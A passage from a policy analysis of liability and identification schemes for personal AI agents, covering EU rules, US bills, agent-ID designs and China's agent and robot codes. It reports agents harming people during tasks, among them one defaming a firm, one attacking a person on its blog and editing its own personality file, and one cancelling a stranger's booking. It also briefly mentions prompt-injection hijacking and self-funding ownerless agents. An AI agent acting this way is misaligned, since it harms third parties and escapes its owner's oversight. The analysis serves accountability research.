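The starting date may cause disputes about products that change constantly. Dots, for example, reached the European Economic Area a week before that date. Courts may have to decide whether a later subscription or a major update brings an agent under the new rules.

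The directive deals with manufacturers, so a claim against a private owner depends mostly on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

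The proposal would probably not have helped the building firm much. The presumption would have applied to a personal, non-professional user only if they had materially interfered with how the AI operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. A non-expert who left the settings alone would usually have avoided the presumption.

The EU's AI Act also exempts private users from the duties it places on deployers. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The woman is not a deployer when she uses her agent to try to recover her own deposit, but a plumber who has the same agent chase unpaid invoices would be. The plumber would not necessarily have much more to do, because many of the duties for deployers concern high-risk systems.

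Despite this exclusion, the firm could sue the woman for damages under national law. But the Act gives her no duties as a deployer that a court could use to judge whether she was careful, so the firm would have to rely on general ideas of reasonable care.

### What users agree to

Providers' terms of service usually place a lot of responsibility on users. In 2025, OpenAI told users in its consumer terms to check outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them. That is reasonable when a chatbot drafts an email, but unrealistic when an agent publishes a post while its owner is asleep.

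The same terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If that limit applied to a Dots subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, however much she had to pay the building firm. Consumer protection law may override such limits in some countries. OpenClaw's open-source licence disclaims all warranties and all liability.

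The building firm never accepted these terms, so they cannot take away its claim against the provider. They mainly affect who bears the loss after a victim has won against the user. The firm might even use the terms as evidence against the woman, since they contain a warning to check the agent's work. This evidence would be fairly weak if the provider encouraged her in its advertisements to let the agent work unattended.

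### Three federal proposals

The gaps matter more in the United States because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build, according to Stanciuc. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not make clear who is liable for hacks by AI agents. Members of Congress have made three proposals that would hold different people responsible.

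| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | The AI has a defective design, lacks adequate warnings, breaks an express warranty or is unreasonably dangerous |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | The agent hacks a computer and the operator or developer meets a test of knowledge or carelessness |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Their AI causes harm, even if they took reasonable care |

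The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, says deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that, under the bill, a deployer includes someone who uses AI for personal purposes. The bill would therefore cover the woman, whom the EU's definition excludes, but she would probably not be liable because she neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it.

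Owners who customise their agents would face more risk of liability. MJ Rathbun's owner gave the agent a personality file and switched it between models, which a court might consider a substantial modification. A court would find it harder to decide who was responsible for the lines that the agent itself added to the file.

Under a proposed federal bill, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would protect ordinary owners when the developer is a large company, but less so when the developer is a volunteer or has gone out of business. The bill's table of contents, published by the U.S. Congress, also lists limits on unconscionable liability clauses and a public register of foreign AI providers. The register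 might help a victim find the company responsible for a foreign model that somebody runs at home.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking, and developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

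The bill would partly address Weil's warning, since prosecutors could charge a careless developer without proving that anyone intended a particular break-in. But the test for operators again favours people who understand little, because a non-expert may not know, as an engineer might, that an agent is likely to look for weaknesses in a booking system. The bill would also not help the building firm, because the woman's agent used her own account and did not hack anything.

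Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It seems the most useful of the three proposals to a stranger harmed by a hosted agent, because the stranger would not have to prove that either the sleeping owner or the provider was careless. Its value to the building firm depends on whether the final text covers lost income and damaged reputations. Victims of self-hosted agents would still need to find a developer who could pay.

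The AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

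## Designs for linking an AI agent to a responsible person

None of these liability rules would help the building firm if it couldn't find out whose agent had accused it. Since 2024, researchers and engineers have published several designs for an agent ID. The designs differ in what the ID identifies and how easily a stranger can learn the owner's name.

### What an ID attaches to

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail, and much of the later debate starts from that paper.

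The paper compares an AI's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. The ID would attach to an "instance", roughly one user's conversation with an AI system. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. The building firm would learn little from an ID that identified only a product with millions of users.

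The ID consists of a unique string and attached information, or links to it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. This list doesn't include the owner's name. They think a user's identity may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI to critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. In ordinary cases, the company running the agent could keep a private record of which account each ID belongs to. The firm would use the ID to find the company, which could then identify the woman from its records.

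A forged ID could lead the firm to the wrong person. The reviews site therefore needs to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures largely establish the first two. An attacker could still copy a genuine ID onto another agent, so the paper suggests binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, though even then the site has to trust the issuer.

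In one of the paper's examples, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing an AI company that issues none, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without them.

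Other designs supply parts of such a system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a token that records which tasks a user has authorised an agent to do, which could help a court decide whether the woman had asked for the posts. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), by Guerreiro (Cloudflare), Kirazci (Amazon) and Meunier (Cloudflare), proposes a machine-readable card that gives websites an agent's identity and purpose and the keys for checking its signatures. Neither design is mainly meant to give an injured stranger the name of an individual owner.

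### From registration to the owner's name

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that aims to link an AI agent to a responsible person without showing everyone who the owner is. Their article in the online magazine AI Frontiers reports on an August 2026 workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It only outlines the cryptography, but login systems already use most of the necessary techniques.

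Suppose the woman had registered her agent before asking it to recover her deposit. She would have proved her identity to a registry run by a third party, and her agent's software would have created two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The agent would keep the private key secret and use it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key could check those signatures but not forge them. The registry would record that the public key belongs to an agent for which she is responsible.

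The registry also stores an "agent profile", which covers the models and software behind the agent, the owner's identity, and what she has authorised the agent to do. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow, releasing them only when certain conditions are met.

The agent shows others only a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different number for the same person. A registry could produce these numbers by putting the woman's account number, the website's name and its own secret through a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse. The reviews site would receive the same number at every visit, so it could recognise the agent. Her bank would receive a different number, so the two could not match their records by comparing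 numbers.

When the agent signs in at the reviews site, it sends its number and a statement, signed by the registry, that an identified person is responsible for it. The site replies with a random message, which the agent signs with its private key to show that it has not copied someone else's statement. This confirms that the agent is registered without revealing who owns it. For more assurance, the site could request part of the profile from the registry, such as whether the owner had authorised the agent to publish posts. Checking is optional, so a small forum might ignore IDs, while a bank might ask for the owner's name before a large transfer.

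The next morning the building firm complains to the reviews site, which has stored the agent's number with the posts. The firm takes that number to the registry. The registry can look up the woman, but under the proposal it would release data held in escrow only through "due process of law" after an agent had caused harm. The firm would normally have to convince a court that it had a plausible claim. Once the court ordered disclosure, the firm could ask the woman to take the posts down, or sue her.

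Hadfield and colleagues say the system could start without new legislation, since companies could adopt it voluntarily. It would help a firm that had lost two jobs a good deal, but would be much less useful to the gym customer in Melbourne, whose loss was too small to justify a court application. A registry could help with small claims by forwarding complaints to owners without naming them, although the published design does not include this.

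If an agent uses a different number at each website, a website also has no warning that another has blocked it for malfunctioning. Chan and colleagues wanted IDs partly because blocking a malfunctioning agent on one website does not stop it from moving to another. The registry could link complaints from different websites to the same agent, but only if it collected them and had the power to act.

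### A chip or a legal person

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single permanent ID that an agent would use everywhere. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Drake submitted the October 27, 2026 version as an individual, and it expires on April 30, 2027 unless Drake replaces it.

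Drake borrows the structure of the domain name system. Competing companies called registrars would enrol agents, and one central registry would keep their IDs unique. At the two highest levels of assurance, the ID depends on a security chip in a computer or on a physical token such as a YubiKey. The private key never leaves the device, and each device can support only one identity, even after that identity is retired. Agents that run purely in software can also register, but the system labels their proof as weaker.

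The chip shows that the same agent has come back, but not who owns it. Drake's system allows an agent to have a human operator but does not require one, and the central record must not contain operators' contact details. A registrar may collect these if it chooses to or if the law requires it. The building firm could therefore reliably prove which agent wrote the posts and still have nobody to sue. Drake's version of May 2026 let the record optionally include an operator's email address.

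Drake also gives nobody the power to cancel an identity for an agent's misbehavior. Each website decides which agents to block. This protects owners from a registry that abuses its power, but the registry can't stop a harmful agent. There is little outside evidence of demand so far, because Drake operates the registrar and the two services that the draft lists as accepting its IDs.

Blycha and colleagues argue that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would start with a registry linking every AI system to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal rules while it was running, and revoking its authority would work as a kill switch. Registration would be required to take part in the economy, and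 organisations would admit only registered agents.

This would suit the building firm much better than Drake's registry, because the firm could trace every registered agent to somebody it could sue. But it would demand more of owners. Large organisations have lawyers to draft the rules an agent must follow, whereas the woman could not judge whether such rules were adequate, so her provider would presumably have to write them for her. The proposal is untested, and the paper lists participants who stay outside the framework as one of its limits.

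Agents could fairly easily stay outside an ID system. A police officer can see that a car has no number plate, but a website may not be able to tell that a visitor using an ordinary browser is an agent. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Cloudflare reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human, and much of that is ordinary software that has never had an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expresses doubt that IDs could be extended to all software and suggests, as a stopgap, tests similar to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs. AI is getting better at passing such tests, which also annoy people.

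### Copied and merged agents

An owner can copy an agent in seconds, and an agent can split a task among sub-agents that finish before anyone looks at them. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that records which agents came from which others.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent keep its old ID when a user reloads a saved conversation, because its earlier behaviour is still relevant. If a conversation splits into two branches, each would get a new ID linked to the original. If somebody combines several agents into one, the combination would get its own ID linked to all its parts.

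A company can apply these rules only to changes it can see. A user could break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new one. A user could also run a program at home that combines answers from two companies' models without either company knowing. MJ Rathbun's owner had roughly this kind of setup, switching between several companies' models. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could look for similarities between one customer's conversations, but they consider this so invasive that it may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

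Drake avoids some of these problems by giving an identity to the accountable actor rather than to every running copy. A copy on another computer could not use the original's chip, so it would need its own identity.

Which copy of an agent did the damage may not matter much for compensation, provided all the copies can be traced to the same owner. It matters more for stopping the right copy and finding out what went wrong. A merged agent is harder to deal with if its parts belonged to different people. A victim could use the ID to find both owners, but a court would still have to decide how they should share the damages.

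### Stolen credentials and false names

If a thief stole an owner's credential and used it for an agent that defrauded someone, the victim would trace the agent to the owner, who would have to explain that it belonged to someone else. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to point out flaws in the system. They say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. This matters especially for non-expert owners, who would struggle to rebut technical evidence.

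Drake's draft deals well with simple theft. A website must check that whoever presents a login token also controls the private key linked to it, so a copied token is useless by itself. Drake also suggests that tokens expire after about five minutes. But malicious software on the woman's computer could use the chip to sign messages, or a web page could trick her agent into following an attacker's instructions. In both cases the signatures would be genuine and the ID would correctly identify her agent, but this wouldn't show that she had done anything wrong.

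An owner who loses her device can replace it using a backup device she has already enrolled. Without a backup, she permanently loses control of the identity. Drake intends this, because an attacker could otherwise take over somebody else's identity by pretending to have lost a device. An owner who sells her laptop must first disable its link to the agent, or the buyer can sign as her agent. Many people would forget to do this, just as drone owners forget to update the register after a sale.

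A person planning a fraud would probably register under a false name or pay someone else to register. Special hardware prevents neither. It makes false identities more expensive, but if each device cost $50, a hundred would cost $5,000, which a profitable fraud could easily cover. A dishonest registrar could avoid this expense by inventing the devices. Drake acknowledges that the central registry could not detect invented devices by itself, and relies on audits and on removing dishonest registrars.

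Hadfield and colleagues' design relies on a registry to identify the real person behind each agent, so it depends on how carefully the registry checks identities. The registry could require the same documents that a bank does, but this would also exclude some honest people. Even perfect checks would not stop a fraudster from registering an agent to a judgment-proof company.

### When the owner dies or disappears

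*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it harms somebody. A register that still listed the dead owner would be of little use to the victim.

Leibo and colleagues compare an ownerless AI agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and, if the owner does not appear, sell it to pay the victim. The rule exists because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving ownerless agents a limited legal status for the same practical reason, so that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

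The comparison with ships has some weaknesses. A ship is valuable and must eventually enter a port, whereas an agent might own only enough to pay for next month's servers, and seizing one copy would not stop another running in a different country. It would also be hard to sue an agent that nobody can identify, so legal status would still require some kind of ID.

Hadfield and colleagues object more broadly that people might use an agent's legal status to escape their own liability. An owner could put a risky agent into a legal entity with $100 in its account and leave that entity liable for any harm. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to provide the money while the owner was still alive. They also point out that existing rules on liability, property and companies may be enough to make people answer for agents.

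Legislators have also started to consider companies that humans own but AI agents run. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill on these companies in August 2026, proposed by President Javier Milei. Delaware had introduced a similar proposal in July. Such a company would survive its founder's death, and the founder's shares would normally pass to heirs. This arrangement would not help with an agent that nobody had put into a company.

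Preventing agents from becoming ownerless may be simpler. Registrations could lapse unless the owner renewed them, as American drone registrations do after three years. If websites and banks refused agents whose registrations had lapsed, an agent would gradually lose access after its owner died. Drake instead keeps identities permanently so that an agent's history cannot disappear. Drake's May version left the handling of an operator's death to future extensions.

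Cutting off an agent's money would also help. An agent without a bank account could fund itself with cryptocurrency, which anyone can hold without proving who they are. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents not to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. However, someone could remove this training from a downloadable model by modifying it.

### Surveillance and exclusion

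Tracking a personal agent could reveal more about its owner than a number plate, which shows only where a car has been, because the agent may read the owner's email, book medical appointments and look for a divorce lawyer. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could record an agent's ID as they now record cookies, the small files used to track people across websites. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent, and through it the owner. Hackers or an overreaching government could also obtain the database that connects IDs to people.

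In May, Drake defended permanent, recognisable IDs by arguing that the reasons for protecting human anonymity, such as dignity and free political speech, do not apply to machines. The argument is unconvincing for a personal agent, because a record of its activity is largely a record of its owner's life. In the October version, Drake acknowledges that an ID may indirectly expose information about the person behind the agent.

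Pseudonyms make it harder for websites to combine their records, but they fail if the agent gives every website the same email address. They also do not hide the owner from the registry. If websites contact the registry each time they check an ID, the registry could learn which sites an agent visits. Signed statements that a website can check by itself would avoid this.

Requiring a legal order before disclosure protects owners from curious strangers and from companies that want to silence a critic. It protects them less in countries where courts approve whatever the government requests. Drake's draft notes that no technical rule can make a registrar immune to court orders or seizure. An owner there would be safer if the registry never collected her name, but then a victim could not find her either.

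IDs could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues fear that companies would use IDs to rank users and unfairly refuse some. If only large companies could issue IDs, people who run their own agents might have to switch to those companies' products. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to obtain security certificates. Drake would keep basic registration free and open to agents without special hardware. These measures would help hobbyists, but not people who lack the documents to prove their identity to a registry that requires a real name.

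Requiring IDs only for riskier activities would reduce both surveillance and exclusion. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Their examples of risky activities for agents include opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. Chan and colleagues would focus on large financial transactions and on services that let an AI contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they could do.

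A threshold designed for bank accounts and biological materials has the same weakness as the Australian advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Under that threshold, neither MJ Rathbun nor Andrew Bird's agent would have needed an ID. A rule requiring IDs for agents that contact people would cover the warnings the woman's agent sent about the building firm. But it would also cover nearly every agent that sends email, and therefore most of the owners whose privacy the threshold was meant to protect.

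## Two registration schemes: the US AI AGENT bill and China's agent identity codes

A bill before the US Senate would register the providers of personal agents and give those agents a right to use the largest online platforms. China has published technical standards for agent identities and begun issuing a code to each agent. Both schemes are mainly meant to help agents work with other services, and it is unclear how much either would help an injured stranger find an agent's owner.

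### Access in return for registration

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Warner first introduced the ACCESS Act, a bill on switching between platforms, in 2019, but it never became law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the new bill as complementing his past efforts.

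On June 29, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would let anyone who uses a platform with more than 50 million American customers appoint an agent to act there on the same terms as the user. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents and could not favour its own agent over a competitor's.

Suppose the reviews site in the builder example is that large, and the woman uses a hosted agent. Before the agent could use the site's interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft is unclear about whether the agent could start work during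 that time.

The agent would owe the woman a set of duties that she could not sign away in the terms of service. It would have to:

- protect her data, and use it only for the services she had asked for
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense or causing her foreseeable harm
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- record its actions as it takes them and show her the records on request.

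Software cannot ordinarily owe legal duties, so the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply. If a provider's agents repeatedly broke the rules, the FTC could hold the provider responsible and remove it from the register. The FTC could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Under existing law, the fine for knowingly breaking an FTC rule of this kind can exceed $50,000 per violation, so a fault that affected a thousand users could in theory cost a provider more than $50 million.

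Removing a large provider would cut off every customer's agent at once, so the FTC might hesitate to do it to a product with millions of users. The draft also lets platforms refuse a single agent if it repeatedly helps with fraud or malicious activity. The woman's agent made one mistake, which would probably not qualify. The site could presumably still delete the false posts and apply its usual rules to her account, because the draft gives an agent no more access than its user has.

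The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record of the bill's introduction, lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. There is no sign that the committee has acted on it since. Like the federal liability bills, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### How the bill would link an agent to its user

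The draft requires an agent's request for access on a user's behalf to be "verifiable", and leaves the FTC to define the term. The FTC might require only proof that the site's account holder had authorised the agent, or it might require proof of the account holder's legal name. Only the second would help much to identify someone who had opened the account under an invented name.

Federal standards experts would also have to identify or develop ways for platforms to check an agent's identity, whether its provider had registered, and what the user had authorised. In its July summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office similarly promises that agents will show websites that they have valid authorisation. A website could confirm this without learning who authorised the agent.

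The draft bill requires only providers to join the register, and would not create a list of users and their agents. Warner's summary, however, describes it as a registry of agents, and DLA Piper expects it to track which agents users designate as well as which providers are trusted. CyberScoop reported that people could use the listed providers "to establish human ownership" of agents. The draft does not specify who may consult the register, although it would make public the platforms' security standards and their reports on agents they had refused.

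The building firm would benefit modestly. The woman's agent posted through her own account, so the reviews site already has information that could help trace her. If the agent had used the new interface, the site would also know that software wrote the posts and which company supplied it. That could spare the firm an argument over whether the woman wrote them herself, and it would identify the supplier as a defendant with more money. The firm would probably still need a court order to get the woman's name.

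The agent's records might help the firm too, but the draft gives only the user a right to see them and lets her have them deleted. If she had told the agent to clear its history every evening, the best evidence of what happened might be gone before the firm complained. A court can penalise someone who destroys evidence after learning of a dispute, but routine deletion before then would be hard to criticise.

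### Mistakes that hurt someone else

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the AI AGENT bill would not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. For example, a user might ask for "a good hotel in New York" and get a much more expensive booking than they expected. The hotel would say it had accepted a valid order from a registered agent, and the user would say they had never agreed to that price. Both would have to rely on existing contract and payment law.

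The hotel's guest is a user, so the agent owes the guest duties, but the building firm is a stranger. The draft lets only users, large platforms and agents themselves complain to the FTC, and it gives strangers no right to sue. If one agent defamed a thousand businesses on behalf of one person, the fine would still be calculated using at most one affected user.

The firm could try to rely on the duty of care, because the draft does not expressly limit the agent's duty to its user. An ordinarily prudent person would check a company's name before accusing it of taking deposits and disappearing. In ordinary negligence cases, some American courts treat a breach of a statute as evidence of carelessness, but usually only if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant. The draft is plainly meant to protect users, so the argument would be difficult.

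The duties to the user might protect strangers indirectly. A false accusation exposes the woman to a defamation claim, which is arguably a foreseeable harm to her, and it goes beyond her request for her deposit back. She could complain to the FTC on both grounds, and the FTC could make the provider fix the fault. But this protects strangers only when the mistake also hurts the owner. An agent can harm a stranger while staying loyal to its user, as when Andrew Bird's agent in Melbourne cancelled someone else's place on a waiting list and Bird moved up.

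The draft touches on this problem. It would set up a group of federal agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government when agents act because of fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The building firm's loss fits that description quite well, but the description leaves out individuals such as Scott Shambaugh, whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked on its blog.

Warner cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face when promoting his AI bills. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the intrusion involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents. The AI AGENT Act would not have applied to them, because it covers agents that users appoint and these were the company's own test agents.

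### People who run their own agents

Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies. But the June draft defines a provider as anyone who operates or offers such an agent, and expressly includes a user who operates one solely for themselves. If that clause becomes law, an OpenClaw owner who wants her agent to use a large platform's interface will have to register with the FTC as a provider.

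This would make the owner of a self-hosted agent easier to trace than the customer of a large company. A victim who searched the register would find Meta's name and need Meta to look up the customer, while the OpenClaw owner's entry would presumably identify her directly.

It would also give her a provider's duties. She would have to take reasonable measures to secure the agent, keep its records and make sure it acted prudently, and the draft sets no lower standard for individuals. She would owe most of these duties to herself, which makes little sense when the people at risk are strangers. The FTC could write simpler terms for hobbyists, and it could normally fine her only if she knew, or should have known, that she was breaking its rules. Still, a novice's confirmation on a form that her agent is secure would be little evidence that it is.

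She could avoid the form altogether, because the draft requires registration only for agents that use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Dots and OpenClaw can both use websites in roughly this way. A platform might try to detect and block such agents, but if it failed, she would get much the same service without registering.

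The definition of a "custodial user agent" has a similar weakness, because it covers only agents that a user has authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. An agent that hides what it is, or whose owner gave it vague and open-ended instructions, may fall outside the scheme. The bill would give registered providers access to platforms, which should attract companies such as OpenAI but offers much less to an owner who values anonymity.

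### China's guidelines

China's approach starts from the agent rather than its provider. On May 8, 2026, the country's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the standardised application and innovative development of AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines". They set goals for officials and companies, but are not a statute a victim could sue under.

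The Opinions reportedly distinguish three levels of decision: those that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. They also reportedly include plans for a registration platform and digital identities for agents.

The three levels could be useful when owners are absent, because they would force developers to decide in advance which steps must wait until the owner wakes up. Much depends on who sorts the decisions. If the woman can put "post on review sites" in the third level with one click at installation, the classification will change little. If the rules reserved public accusations for the user, the agent would have to wait until morning, though she would probably approve this accusation anyway.

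The guidelines are industrial policy as well as safety policy. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links them to Beijing's aim of integrating AI widely across the economy by 2027. Binding rules may follow, since the government's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

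On July 1, a national standards committee also issued more detailed security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The guidelines do not seem to be intended for private owners who run agents at home.

### What an agent's code identifies

China has built more of its system than the United States has. In June it announced seven national documents on connecting agents, known together as GB/Z 185-2026. More than 70 companies helped the industry ministry write them. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* describes them as "guiding technical documents" and reports that officials wanted to fix weak traceability, among other problems. They recommend practices but do not by themselves require anyone to get an identity code.

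The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the procedure. A registration company first verifies the agent. It then opens an account for the agent, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials that the agent uses to prove its identity. Before two agents work together, each checks the other's credentials. The registration company can later suspend, restore or revoke the agent's identity.

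Suspension could help a victim, because an agent without valid credentials would lose access to any service that required them, even if nobody had found the owner. But the building firm would have to persuade the registration company to act, and the ministry's explanation includes no procedure for complaints from outsiders.

The code identifies the agent, but it is less clear whether the record behind it also names an owner. The ministry mentions the agent's identity, account, credentials and abilities, but no owner or other person who must answer for it. It describes users as the people who start tasks and receive the results. The registration company presumably knows who applied for the code, but the applicant for a commercial agent would probably be the company that built or runs it. In that case, the code would lead to the woman's provider rather than to her.

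China's Cybersecurity Law already requires many online services to check their users' real identities, so a Chinese reviews site could often work out whose account an agent had used without the code. The code would help most when an agent acted through its own account, or when a victim wanted to know which of several agents had done the damage.

The woman's agent also probably would not have had to show a code, because the standards govern how agents connect with other agents and with outside tools. An agent that posts on an ordinary website through its owner's account may never use a service that requires agent credentials, much like the American agents that use a browser.

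So far, few agents have codes. Officials issued the first ones, to more than 2,000 agents in key industries, at a ceremony in Beijing in July, according to a state broadcaster's report republished by 卢 (2026) in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*. The report calls the code a traceable digital identity card but does not mention any agents belonging to private individuals.

Access has widened since then. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, opened its own identity network for trial operation. The network registers and verifies agents, looks up their addresses and helps them find other agents with the abilities they need. According to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, a report in the financial newspaper 证券时报, the academy invited companies, telecoms operators, universities and developers to apply. A hobbyist who builds agents could perhaps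 join as a developer, but the invitation doesn't list people who only use an agent, for example to chase a deposit.

### Robot codes name the maker

China's plans for robots are closer to a binding rule. On November 6, 2026, the industry ministry published draft measures that would give every robot a unique code, and invited comments until December 5. The code would consist of a maker's number, a product description, a serial number and further digits, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026). The code's technical standard is officially voluntary, but IT之家 explains that such a standard becomes binding in practice once an administrative rule requires people to follow it.

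The draft extends an earlier scheme that tracks humanoid robots from the factory to scrapping. By May, that scheme had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

If a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian and drove away, its code would identify the maker and the individual robot, as a chassis number does for a car. The code could also help the maker recall other robots with the same fault. A car's number plate leads to its keeper, but the reported parts of the robot code include nothing about an owner. A scheme that follows robots through their working lives might record who has each one, though IT之家's report does not mention this.

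Knowing the maker may be enough for the pedestrian to bring a product liability claim, but it would not be enough for a claim that a shopkeeper had sent the robot out with a broken wheel.

### Comparing what a victim could find

| | US bill (June draft) | China's agent codes | China's draft robot codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Providers, including people who run an agent for themselves | Individual agents | Individual robots, with their makers |
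| Who can look it up | Platforms could check an agent's registration; public access is unspecified | Other agents and services can check credentials; public access to the record is unclear | Unclear |
| What a victim gains | A provider to complain about or sue under existing law | A fixed identity for the agent, which the registration company can suspend | The maker's name |
| What an individual must do | Authorise a hosted agent; register and meet a provider's duties if she runs her own | No known duty to register | No known duty; the maker would normally assign the code |

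The American draft would make it easier to find a company that can pay, because it registers providers and makes them answerable to a regulator. Under China's system, it would be easier to recognise a particular agent when it comes back, which matters to a website deciding whether to block one customer's agent or every agent from the same company. This might also matter to the building firm if the woman's agent had repeated its accusation on a second site.

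Neither scheme requires insurance or creates a new claim for damages. A German number plate, by contrast, can be traced to a liable keeper and an insurer. The building firm could use either register to identify the registered party and would still have to prove the same defamation or negligence case.

Ordinary owners have little to do under either scheme as long as they use a hosted agent. That seems right for someone like the woman with the builder, who could add nothing useful to a technical registration. The schemes are harder to apply to owners who run their own agents and don't want to be found. An owner like MJ Rathbun's would have no reason to apply for a Chinese code, and could avoid the American register by having the agent use websites as a person does.

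## What the car and drone rules imply for personal AI agents

The following table compares the car and drone rules with the American and Chinese schemes for agents on the four tasks of accountability. Most of Britain's 2024 rules are not yet in force, and the AI AGENT bill has not passed.

| | Finding someone responsible | Compensating the victim | Preventing the next harm | Explaining and correcting |
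|---|---|---|---|---|
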